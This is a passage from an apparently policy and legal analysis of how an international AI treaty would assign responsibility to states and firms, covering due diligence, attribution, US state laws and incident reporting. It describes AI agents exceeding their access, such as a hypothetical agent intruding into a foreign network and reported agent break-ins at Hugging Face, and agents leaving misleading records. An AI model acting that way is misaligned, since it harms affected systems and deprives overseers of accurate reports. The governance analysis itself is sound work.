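A state may be responsible for its own inaction even when a private person's act is not attributed to it. Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by private persons under its jurisdiction. Iran was responsible on this basis during the first days of the embassy seizure, because it had failed to protect the building or to end the occupation promptly.

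The ICJ's 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica genocide distinguished a state's own acts from its failure to prevent the acts of others. Serbia had supported the Bosnian Serb forces that carried out the killings, but the Court did not find that it had directed or effectively controlled the operation, so the genocide did not count as Serbia's own act. The Court still held that Serbia had breached its separate duty to prevent genocide, because it had influence over those forces and did not use it. The Court awarded no financial compensation for this breach because it could not establish that Serbian efforts would have averted the massacre.

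Due diligence can also make a state responsible when nobody knows who carried out an act. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, with the loss of more than forty lives. The ICJ never determined who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The judges accepted indirect evidence of that knowledge, since a foreign state can hardly gather direct proof in territory another government controls. The same reasoning could apply to a data centre so large that the host government must have noticed its power supply.

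What counts as reasonable depends on what the state knew and what it could do. A government that licenses large clusters, inspects them and prosecutes violators may have met its duty even if it misses one illegal training run. A government with no register of chips would have trouble making that defence, especially if other countries had warned it. Courts might expect less of a poor country with a handful of data centres.

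A treaty's wording can change the standard. In Scher and colleagues' draft, each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence in its jurisdiction. Read literally, this requires the state to achieve a result, so it would be in breach if a firm succeeded, even if its inspectors had been diligent. The draft's duty to make "reasonable efforts" over loose chips is closer to due diligence. A treaty can also replace the ordinary attribution rules. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company conducts them. An AI treaty with a similar clause would not need the effective-control test for private developers.

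Some lawyers think states already have a duty to act on AI risk, even without an AI treaty. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the right to life obliges governments to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse postponing measures against serious harm. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact legal scope, and the principle provides no figure comparable to a compute threshold. It would be easier to accuse a state of breaching this duty if it had ignored AI risk altogether than if it had chosen weak rules.

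### A court that would not enforce the judgment

Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may not invoke "the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to perform a treaty. The United States never ratified the convention, but customary international law contains the same principle. Article 46 allows a narrow exception when a leader obviously broke a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties. A president who signed an AI agreement and then lost a vote on the implementing statute would not ordinarily qualify.

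Article 27 settles responsibility between states, but it doesn't make a provincial court obey, as *Medellín v. Texas* showed in 2008. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death. A treaty required the authorities to tell him that he could contact his consulate, and they hadn't. In 2004 the ICJ ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of fifty other Mexicans. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, but the Texas courts refused.

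The US Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. It agreed that the ICJ's judgment bound the United States internationally. But it held that the treaties behind the judgment were not "self-executing", meaning that American courts could not enforce them until Congress passed a statute, and that the president could not turn them into domestic law by himself. Congress passed no such statute, and Texas executed Medellín that August. The following January, the ICJ found that the United States had breached an order to prevent the execution.

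So the United States was responsible for an execution that its president had tried to stop. The same could happen under an AI agreement that required a training run to end, if no domestic statute gave officials the power to end it. Other parties could hold the United States responsible, but the run would continue. Congress could avoid the problem by passing such a statute before the agreement took effect.

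Federal governments sometimes avoid this exposure with a federal clause, which reduces their duties in matters that belong to their states or provinces. The one in the World Heritage Convention requires the federal government only to inform the provinces of the treaty's provisions on such matters and recommend that they adopt them. A similar clause in an AI treaty would accurately reflect the division of power, but it would also let a province that wanted to attract data centres decline to adopt the treaty's rules.

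### Four invented violations

The tests are easier to compare on concrete cases. Suppose a treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires each party to take reasonable steps to prevent private violations.

A defence laboratory might train a model above the limit after the minister has forbidden it. If the laboratory is part of the ministry, the state has broken the treaty, because the laboratory is an organ under Article 4 and its disobedience is irrelevant under Article 7. The outcome is less certain if a company runs the laboratory under contract, as companies run the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Article 7 does not cover private persons who are merely following instructions under Article 8. If the company does not exercise governmental authority, a tribunal would have to decide whether the run was incidental to the work the ministry ordered or went clearly beyond it. The same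 run could therefore have different legal consequences depending on whether a government employs its scientists directly or hires a contractor.

If a private developer in another country does the same thing alone, none of the attribution tests applies, so the training is not the state's act. The state's responsibility then depends on due diligence, including whether it had a licensing law, whether anyone checked the firm's chips, and what officials did when they found out. If they learned of the run in its second week and let it finish, the state would be responsible for failing to stop it. If they then moved the model into government service, Article 11 could make the run itself the state's act.

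In a third violation, an engineer runs the training at night and hides it from the firm's managers. The firm may escape punishment at home because it was deceived, but the deception does not make the training run an act of state. It does affect what the government could reasonably have discovered, because even the firm did not know about the run. Investigators might ask whether the law required developers to keep usage logs that no single employee could alter.

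The firm may report its permitted runs to the national authority, which then declares them to the treaty body. The concealed run is private, but the declaration that omits it is an official act of the state. Whether the false declaration breaches the treaty depends on whether the state promised accuracy or only an honest report of what it knew. Drafters who overlook this distinction could make a state responsible for the engineer's lie even if the treaty excuses it from responsibility for the run.

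Finally, a firm's AI agent, a model that can act on computer systems by itself, enters a foreign government's network without being asked to. A later section describes an incident involving Australia's Medicare portal that raises similar issues. The treaty's training limit doesn't help the victim, which would have to rely on general rules, such as the duty to respect other states' sovereignty. The articles refer to organs, persons and entities, and an AI agent has no legal personality in the usual sense, so the natural approach is to look at whoever deployed it. A private firm is not an organ of the state, and neither is its agent. Even if the state had instructed the firm to do something else, that would not normally make the intrusion the state's act.

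Once the home state learned of the intrusion, it would still have to make the firm stop the agent, and it should probably investigate. Before the intrusion, its duty would depend on how foreseeable such behaviour was. The state could reasonably answer a charge under Article 8 by saying that nobody asked the agent to intrude, but this would be a weak defence to a charge of negligence, particularly if agents from the same firm had done it before.

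### A convention that lets each party choose

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no compute threshold, but it shows how governments handled the distinction between public and private conduct when they had to agree on a text.

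Article 3 applies the convention's rules directly to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Each party must also address risks from other private actors in a manner that fits the convention's purpose. It can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to those actors or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. A multinational developer could therefore face the convention's full rules in one country and looser measures in another, while both governments comply.

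When North Macedonia signed, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, praised this freedom for states to fit the measures to their own legal and institutional systems, according to the Macedonian news site Meta.mk. The freedom makes it easier for governments to join, but it also makes a breach harder to prove, because other parties would have to show that a measure was inappropriate, not just that a firm had caused harm.

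The convention's exemptions remove much of what a treaty on dangerous AI would need to cover. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would therefore not cover the disobedient defence laboratory or, in most cases, a private training run before release.

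Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, counted sixteen countries and the EU as signatories to the convention after its first year. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists later signatures by Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia and Albania, bringing the total to at least nineteen countries by mid-June 2026. The United States signed on the opening day, under President Biden. China took no part in the negotiations.

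Signing does not bind a country to carry out the convention. The convention can enter into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had approved ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three required from members, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. Ten other signatories, including Canada, Japan and Israel, had not ratified by mid-June.

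### Three levels of attribution

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, propose the Tripartite Attribution Framework for cyber operations that autonomous systems carry out. They assess each operation at three levels, separating questions that public accusations often conflate. A finding at one level does not imply a finding at another.

| Level | Question | Evidence or standard |
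|---|---|---|
| Technical | Which state's system acted? | Several independent forensic signs, such as reused code, servers and timing |
| Operational | Who deployed it? | A record that identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system |
| Command | Who commanded the deployment? | A commander who knew, or should have known, what kind of acts the system would carry out and failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful use |

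Malik and colleagues argue that Article 4 is the right legal basis when a military cyber command deploys a system. The command is an organ of the state, so its operation is the state's act whether a person or a machine carried out the last step. Lawyers who turn instead to Article 8 and effective control make the case harder than it needs to be. The argument is convincing for armed forces and intelligence agencies, but it does not help with an agent that belongs to a private firm.

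The command level is harder to satisfy because it concerns a person's criminal liability. Malik and colleagues cite the Blaškić case, in which the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges rejected a negligence standard and required that a commander have information that gave notice of offences, not just awareness of some slight risk. The statute of the International Criminal Court is broader, since it also covers military commanders who "should have known". But an autonomous system may act so fast that its commander gets no warning before the harm occurs.

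Malik and colleagues apply the framework to three known operations. One is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. They rate the technical evidence against the United States and Israel as strong, but find no public record of who authorised the deployment, so the evidence does not yet meet the framework's operational and command levels.

The NotPetya malware, which spread from Ukraine in 2017, caused an estimated $10 billion in damage across 65 countries. Malik and colleagues consider technical attribution to Russia resolved, based on a 2020 American indictment of six officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. The indictment cited reused code for stealing passwords and wiping disks, and servers that overlapped with those used in an earlier intrusion. Nobody has documented who authorised the malware to spread beyond Ukraine.

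Volt Typhoon is the American name for a campaign of intrusions into US infrastructure that the US cyber defence agency attributed to China. The intruders relied on tools already present on their victims' machines, so they left few distinctive traces. Malik and colleagues rate the technical evidence as weak. They also judge that the level of command behind the campaign can't be determined, because no public record describes how China's security ministry and army divide command over such operations.

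These findings are in tension with the paper's abstract, which calls legal attribution "resolvable" in the three cases. The paper rates the operational and command levels as unmet in all of them. The framework also requires more than the law of state responsibility does. If GRU officers launched NotPetya as part of their official work, Article 4 makes it Russia's act, even if no one ever finds the authorisation record. That record would help to show whether Russia's leaders ordered the worldwide spread or lost control of it, and to distinguish a state-directed violation, which the leadership orders or knowingly permits, from an unauthorised one.

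The framework remains a proposal, and its test cases are cyber operations rather than breaches of AI treaties. Stuxnet and NotPetya spread by programmed rules, and public advisories on Volt Typhoon describe human operators, so the paper's description of that campaign as AI-driven is doubtful. Malik and colleagues also say that their contribution is a fourth level, which would give legislatures notice within 72 hours, and that they restate the three legal levels only as far as that argument requires. The evidence for an illegal training run would instead be records of whose chips did the work, who booked them, and who approved the run knowing its size. A private developer would hold most of those records, and even a complete set might show only that the firm had acted alone.

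## How treaty duties pass from the capital to the data centre

If diplomats accept a limit on training runs, most of the engineers who have to observe it will never read the treaty. In a large country, the limit might pass from the central government to a national regulator, a provincial or state office, a cloud operator that rents out chips, an AI developer, and finally the team that trains the model. At each step, instructions have to go down and information has to come back up, but the body receiving the instructions often gains if neither happens.

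| Link | What must go down | What must come back | What the lower body gains if neither happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central government to regulator | A law, a budget and powers of inspection | A national register of chips and large runs | It avoids fights with ministries that promote AI |
| Regulator to provincial or state office | Inspection standards and a list of sites | Inspection results, building permits, power use | It keeps investment, jobs and tax revenue |
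| Provincial or state office to cloud operator | Licence conditions | Who rents the chips and how much they use | It keeps a large customer and saves the cost of checking |
| Cloud operator to developer | A cap written into the contract | The purpose and planned size of each run | It gets a stronger model and keeps its plans secret |
| Developer to training team | A compute budget and an order to stop when it runs out | Logs of every run, including restarts | It finishes the experiment on schedule |

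A government can also gain by signing the treaty but never funding its regulator. It gets the diplomatic credit, keeps its AI industry happy and has very little to declare.

Cloud operators are in a good position to check on developers because they already keep useful records. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that billing data and basic hardware readings would probably show whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much compute the job used. An operator can also cut a customer off. Without access to the customer's code and data, however, the operator can't tell what data the developer trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. It also sees only its own chips, so a training run split between two operators may look small to both.

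Some leading developers own their data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a cloud company, so the operator is reporting on itself or on a business partner. For that reason, Heim and colleagues want the same duties to cover a firm's internal use of chips. Their case study was an American executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The chain can also cross a border. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the American chip rule of 16 November was aimed at Chinese developers that rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. A provincial office in China has no power to inspect such a site, and the host government has little power over the developer's staff in China.

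### Small failures add up

Suppose each link works with probability 0.95, meaning that the instruction gets through and honest information comes back. If failures are independent, all five links to one data centre work with probability 0.95^5, or about 0.77. In a country with four such sites, all 20 links work with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. At least one site therefore has a failed link about two times in three, even though every official and manager is reliable by ordinary standards.

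The figure of 0.95 is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. The calculation gives the chance that the treaty's duties reach every site. The chance that they fail to reach at least one site overstates how often anyone would break the treaty, because a developer that does not want to exceed the limit will stay below it even if the regulator never contacts it.

Real failures often have a common cause. If the four sites are in the same province, they share the first two links, so only fourteen separate links have to work, and the chance that all four sites are in order rises to 49 per cent. But the chance that all four fail together also rises, from 0.3 per cent to about 10 per cent, because one unfunded regulator or one obliging provincial office is enough to make every site fail. To observers abroad, four simultaneous failures would look as if the capital had ordered them.

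Overlapping checks help a lot if they are independent. Suppose a second inspector at each link catches and corrects four failures out of five. Each link then works with probability 0.99, one site is in order with probability 0.95, and all four sites are in order with probability 0.82. A single check at the bottom of the chain does about as well. If a meter in each data centre sent readings straight to the capital, and officials used them to correct four out of five failed sites, all four sites would be in order with probability 0.83. The benefit mostly disappears when the checks use the same records, since two auditors who both rely on the developer's logs will miss the same omission.

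### How a treaty might fail in China

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the London campaign group ControlAI, would halt work on the most powerful AI models for twenty years. It would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and require licences for models above a certain size. National regulators independent of politicians could stop training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. A 2025 study tested this plan against China's political economy and identified four risks.

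The first risk is regulatory capture. The study argues that no Chinese agency can be independent in the way the plan requires, because the central leadership, local governments and favoured firms can all put pressure on it. A regulator might start by accepting one under-reported training run and end up complicit in a forbidden project. The study's examples include attempts in the early 2000s to set up an independent power-sector regulator, and the cancelled share sale of the payments company Ant Group in 2020. The Ant case is also more encouraging, because Chinese regulators stopped the sale two days before trading was due to begin, which shows that a leadership that wants to restrain a giant firm can do so very quickly.

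The study suggests giving up on independence and aiming for competence and openness to checks. Its example is China's civil nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects alongside Chinese agencies within Party-led ministries.

Local interference is the second risk. Local leaders win promotion through growth and investment, so a province might protect an AI developer by filtering the information that reaches the regulator and delaying inspections. The study gives the speech-recognition company iFlytek in Anhui and the data centres of Guizhou as examples of assets a province would want to protect. It recommends that a treaty body offer equipment and training to local offices, which would also let foreigners observe those offices without accusing anyone. It also considers closer Party supervision, citing research that links Party involvement to more transparent food-safety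 regulation, but its author is unsure whether that finding applies to AI.

The third risk is evasion by developers. In the study's scenario, a firm trains several models below the compute threshold, partly on grey-market chips, passes an audit and then merges them into a far more capable system. This may not work, because merging separately trained models does not reliably produce what one large run would. Two other observations in the study are better supported. Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3 came close to Western ones with much less training compute, and extra computing at the time of use can improve a model without adding to its training total. A developer could exploit both without breaking any limit on training.

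It also argues that Chinese firms offer little internal resistance to evasion. Its example is the retailer Pinduoduo, whose shopping app exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect users' data. The proposed remedies are technical, such as copies of a model saved at stages of its training and security features in chips, but they would still need chipmakers, data-centre operators and officials to cooperate. The study suggests that the Party committees inside Chinese technology firms could enforce the rules.

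The fourth risk is that national leaders may have too little incentive to comply. China has a reason to comply while it depends on foreign chips, but that reason weakens as it learns to make its own. According to the study, this will probably be the biggest obstacle to an ambitious treaty, and the same reasoning applies to the United States, which already has the chips. The study proposes keeping both countries in the treaty through trade penalties, access to markets and chips, and a share in the profits of safe AI.

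This analysis has one author and began as a hackathon entry. It contains no interviews with Chinese officials and no data on how they would enforce a compute limit. Its cases come from other industries and illustrate failure, so they can't show how often enforcement in China succeeds. It also doesn't test whether American or European firms would behave better under the same limit.

### What happened with the smog

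The study's best evidence comes from China's air-pollution plan of 2013 to 2017. Local governments in Hebei and Shandong, two industrial provinces, protected their factories by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. According to the study, this changed only when the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed local officials.

Published research strongly suggests that Chinese cities under-reported air pollution. *Effortless Perfection* (2014), by Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang, examined the cities' daily figures for coarse particles, or PM10. In about half of the cities, the figures showed a suspicious break at the cutoff between an officially clean day and a dirty one. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), by Michael Greenstone, Guojun He and colleagues, studied what happened when the central government automated the monitoring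 stations. Reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent at once and stayed higher. The earlier figures had been too low, since the air itself had not suddenly become dirtier.

Automatic monitoring began before the central inspection teams started work in Hebei around the start of 2016, which doesn't fit the claim that inspectors alone made the difference. Evidence is mixed on how long the inspections reduced pollution, and some researchers found that pollution returned after the teams left. Automatic monitors were also vulnerable to tampering. In Linfen, a city in Shanxi province, people working for the local environment chief blocked monitors or sprayed them with water about a hundred times in 2017 and 2018. A court later convicted sixteen of those involved.

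Beijing added a local check on smog that reported directly to the central government. A compute treaty could do the same with meters in data centres. But smog could also be observed in other ways, including by satellite or from a window, while a training run can't be seen from the street. The central government also wanted cleaner air because the public was angry about pollution. It might be less willing to limit its own AI industry.

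### Whether Beijing would direct the cheating

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China's leaders would themselves be the problem. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They write that China favours AI arms control because "Beijing intends to cheat". On their account, Chinese leaders know that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while Communist Party members would make sure nobody obeyed it in China. China is also behind in AI models and chips, so it would gain from any rule that slowed its rivals. They recommend that the United States unilaterally cut off China's access to chips, software and talent.

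They give no source for the statement about Beijing's intentions. As historical support, they cite Germany's violation of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's violations of arms-control treaties. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which the state ran in secret after signing the 1972 ban, fits their account well. The German case is more mixed, because the army hid part of its rearmament from parliament. In December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, revealed to the Reichstag the army's secret dealings with the Soviet Union, and the cabinet fell the next day.

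In the 2025 study, Party members inside firms might enforce a treaty, while Dodge and Hochberg argue that they would organise its evasion. Both could be right about the Party's reach, in which case the outcome depends on what the leadership wants. If the leadership wants to cheat, better reporting from the provinces would only help it cheat more efficiently.

Money and electricity would be some of the best evidence of who is responsible. A training run far above the limit needs thousands of chips and a large power connection. If a central ministry paid for them, the leadership probably knew what they were for. Smuggled chips and money from a provincial investment fund would suggest a local project, though a careful national government could use such a fund to hide its involvement.

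A government's response to a discovered violation also helps show whether its leaders were complicit. A leadership that can't control its parts has reason to close the site, admit inspectors and punish the official who protected it. If it punishes only a junior engineer and the same thing happens in another province a year later, lack of control becomes a less believable explanation. The Linfen prosecutions and the automatic monitors are both evidence that China really wanted to enforce its air rules, because the prosecutions embarrassed the government that brought them and the monitors made the country's own pollution figures look worse.

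Other countries could also offer money and equipment for inspectors. A government that lacks trained inspectors should welcome the offer, while one that intends to cheat has good reason to decline it. But a refusal doesn't prove that a government intends to cheat, because governments also turn away foreign inspectors to protect military or commercial secrets.

The hardest case is a government that could find out what its provinces are doing but prefers not to. Its leaders give no illegal order and can truthfully deny having known. But if they leave the regulator without staff year after year, despite specific warnings, they have in effect chosen not to comply.

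### The American links

Dodge and Hochberg take it almost for granted that Americans would obey a treaty, but their article also gives reasons to doubt this. They describe how restricted chips and American models reach China despite export rules, in a passage they acknowledge the AI model Claude largely wrote. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. At least eleven Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services.

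Enforcement inside the American government has also been uneven. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, for suspected chip smuggling. Lau and colleagues relay a New York Times report that the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. It blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November 2026. Commerce had also approved the sale of 150,000 AI chips to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of those chips had shipped by May.

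In the United States, Congress can pass laws to carry out a treaty even on matters that otherwise belong to the states (*Missouri v. Holland*, 1920), but it can't order state officials to administer those laws (*Printz v. United States*, 1997). The federal government would therefore have to send its own inspectors or persuade the states to help. The Chinese government, by contrast, can give a provincial office an order but may not learn what the office did in response.

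Some states already regulate frontier developers. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office with rule-making powers inside the state's financial regulator. Illinois followed with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a common template, to which Illinois adds independent audits. According to Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, the audits start in 2028, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Illinois law also bars cities and counties from regulating AI, much as some in Washington would like to bar the states.

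None of these laws caps the size of a training run. They require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and California's covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is a hundred times the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training. A developer could therefore break such a treaty without falling under California's law.

### One federal rule or several state ones

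The federal government has repeatedly tried to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December an executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A House draft from June would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

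The executive branch has influenced state legislation even without a federal statute. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill that would have required developers to report safety incidents within 15 days. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to erase state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

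The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed a version that would let more protective state laws survive. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of the month. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's elections, which improves the prospects of her version.

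A single national rule would be simpler for firms and foreign governments, which would have one office to deal with. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, makes a similar argument for one standard across all fifty states. But if the federal regulator were short of staff or under political pressure, no state office could make up for it. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose bill failed, objects to freezing state laws while the technology changes. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." However, state laws would add less protection than their number suggests if a developer sent every state the same false report.

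The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. This power would not be enough to implement a compute limit, because a run can exceed the limit without posing an imminent danger.

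Military and intelligence work would mostly stay outside these rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. It also covers only models used or made available in commerce, so it probably wouldn't cover a model that a defence laboratory trained for its own use. U.S. states can't fill this gap, because the Constitution prevents them from regulating federal operations. China's 2023 rules on generative AI similarly cover services offered to the public but not systems that an organisation develops only for its own use. A treaty that relied on either country's civilian regulator would therefore miss much of what worries the other country's military.

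### Who has to report an incident

The incident channel that the two governments agreed in September carries information from the data centre to the capital. Engineers notice that something has gone wrong, their managers tell a government office, and that office tells the officials who can warn the other country. A government can't pass on information that its firms have withheld. Once firms have to report incidents, the two countries would still have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, as Paul Triolo told VOA.

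The main existing duties differ in who must report and how quickly.

| Place | Who reports | Deadline | Who receives the report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | AI developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or be badly hurt | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority in urgent cases | January 2026 |
| New York | AI developers | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
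| Illinois | AI developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or be badly hurt | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | January 2027 |
| China | Network operators, after serious cyber incidents | One to four hours for most operators | Police, sector regulators or cyberspace offices | November 2025 |

Fisher Phillips, a law firm, notes that New York's short deadline was among the most disputed points in the negotiations there. Illinois Senate Democrats say that members of the public will be able to report incidents in their state too. None of the American offices in the table conducts foreign policy. California's office may forward reports to the federal government but doesn't have to. Under the state's ordinary deadline, a firm could lawfully wait two weeks to report a break-in to a Chinese power company's network, even if the company didn't know who was responsible.

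Some incidents would never be reported to any office. California counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. An AI agent that entered a foreign government's database without hurting anyone would probably not meet that test. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition and would send reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, so the federal government would have the information, though the right department would not yet have it. New York is prepared for a federal system because, according to Davis Polk, its AI office may approve federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports.

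China's deadlines are much shorter, but the duty falls on whoever runs the affected network. If a Chinese firm's agent broke into an American hospital, the affected network would be the hospital's, so the Chinese rule might not require the firm to tell anyone. Firms also have commercial reasons to stay silent. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Chinese AI developers are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", in Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). In October outside researchers reported that a group of agents linked to Tencent had been seeking information from a map application. Tencent's AI division acknowledged unintended web browsing by some agents, but said it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting and that the activity came from tests of other companies' models.

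Governments have their own reason not to require prompt reports. Under the due-diligence rule, a state's responsibility depends partly on what it knew. A government that requires such reports can warn its neighbours sooner, but it loses the defence that it was not told.

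## Divisions inside AI developers

Firms fail to report some incidents to governments because the people who sign the reports don't know about them. Under an AI treaty, a national authority would probably base its declaration on statements by AI developers, and the chief executive would be the obvious person to sign each statement.

Legally, that signature binds the company, a single legal person that employs the researchers, signs the contracts and pays the fines. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. State attorneys general (2026) then addressed a letter to OpenAI as a whole, without needing to know which team was to blame. They told the company that it might have violated state and federal law and asked it to preserve all relevant documents.

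The signature has less effect inside the company. Chief executives rely on what other people tell them, and staff will keep a promise only if someone tells them about it and checks that they are keeping it. A declaration can be false because the chief executive is lying or doesn't know the facts. It can also become false after it is signed, when the firm changes its policy or its leaders.

### Who decides and who knows

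The parts of a developer have different powers and see different things. Details vary between firms, but the general pattern looks like this.

| Part of the firm | What it can decide | What it can see | What it can conceal or miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Who runs the firm; its main policies | Executives' reports and its own inquiries | Misses what executives leave out |
| Executives | Budgets, launches, pauses, and what outsiders hear | Summaries from every team | Can keep incidents from the board; miss what teams don't pass up |
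| Investors | Whether to supply money and, in some cases, chips | Accounts and briefings | Can apply pressure in private; miss most technical detail |
| Research teams | Experiments within a compute budget | Their own training runs | Can mislabel a run; miss its effects outside the firm |
| Safety teams | Usually only advice, sometimes a veto on a launch | Tests of the models they receive | Can soften a finding; miss models that nobody sends them |
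| Security staff | Access rights and network limits | Logs and alarms | Can sit on a breach; miss activity that nobody logs |
| Outside contractors | How to build a test or tool | Their own part of the work | Can hide a mistake to keep a client; miss how the firm uses their work |
| AI agents | Nothing formally; in practice, the steps in a task | Files and systems within reach | Can leave misleading records; may treat a real system as part of a test |

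Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* points out that knowledge of new models' strengths and weaknesses is found mainly in the leading labs, which understand the technology better than regulators do. There is a similar gap in understanding inside each lab, where the directors are usually furthest from the work.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2023 the non-profit's board still controlled the company that built its models. On 17 November four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the removal minutes before the public did.

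The board appointed an interim chief executive, then appointed another two days later. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. By the night of 21 November, Altman had agreed to return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The board formally had the final say, but the staff and Microsoft, who had no vote, were able to reverse its decision in five days because the company was worth little without its researchers and Microsoft's computing power.

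The directors had also depended on Altman for much of their information. Helen Toner, one of those who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown in trust and concluded that his conduct had not required it. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement.

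If Altman had signed a declaration on 16 November that OpenAI would train nothing above an agreed limit, the promise would have bound the company under all of its chief executives that week, as a loan would have. But if the staff had then moved to Microsoft, the promise would have bound a nearly empty company, and the people able to do the training would have worked for a firm that had promised nothing. A limit that applies to everyone in a country avoids this problem, which is a good reason not to rely on promises from named firms.

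In October 2025, OpenAI turned its main business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated mission alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors, while Microsoft held about 27 per cent. At the start, nearly the same people sat on both boards. A safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model, but that power doesn't cover everything that can go wrong before release. The new structure is clearer on paper, but it has not been tested by a conflict like the one in 2023.

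### A promise that its maker rewrote

A developer can also withdraw a promise without any change of leadership. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published the industry's best-known safety commitment, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). In it, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable.

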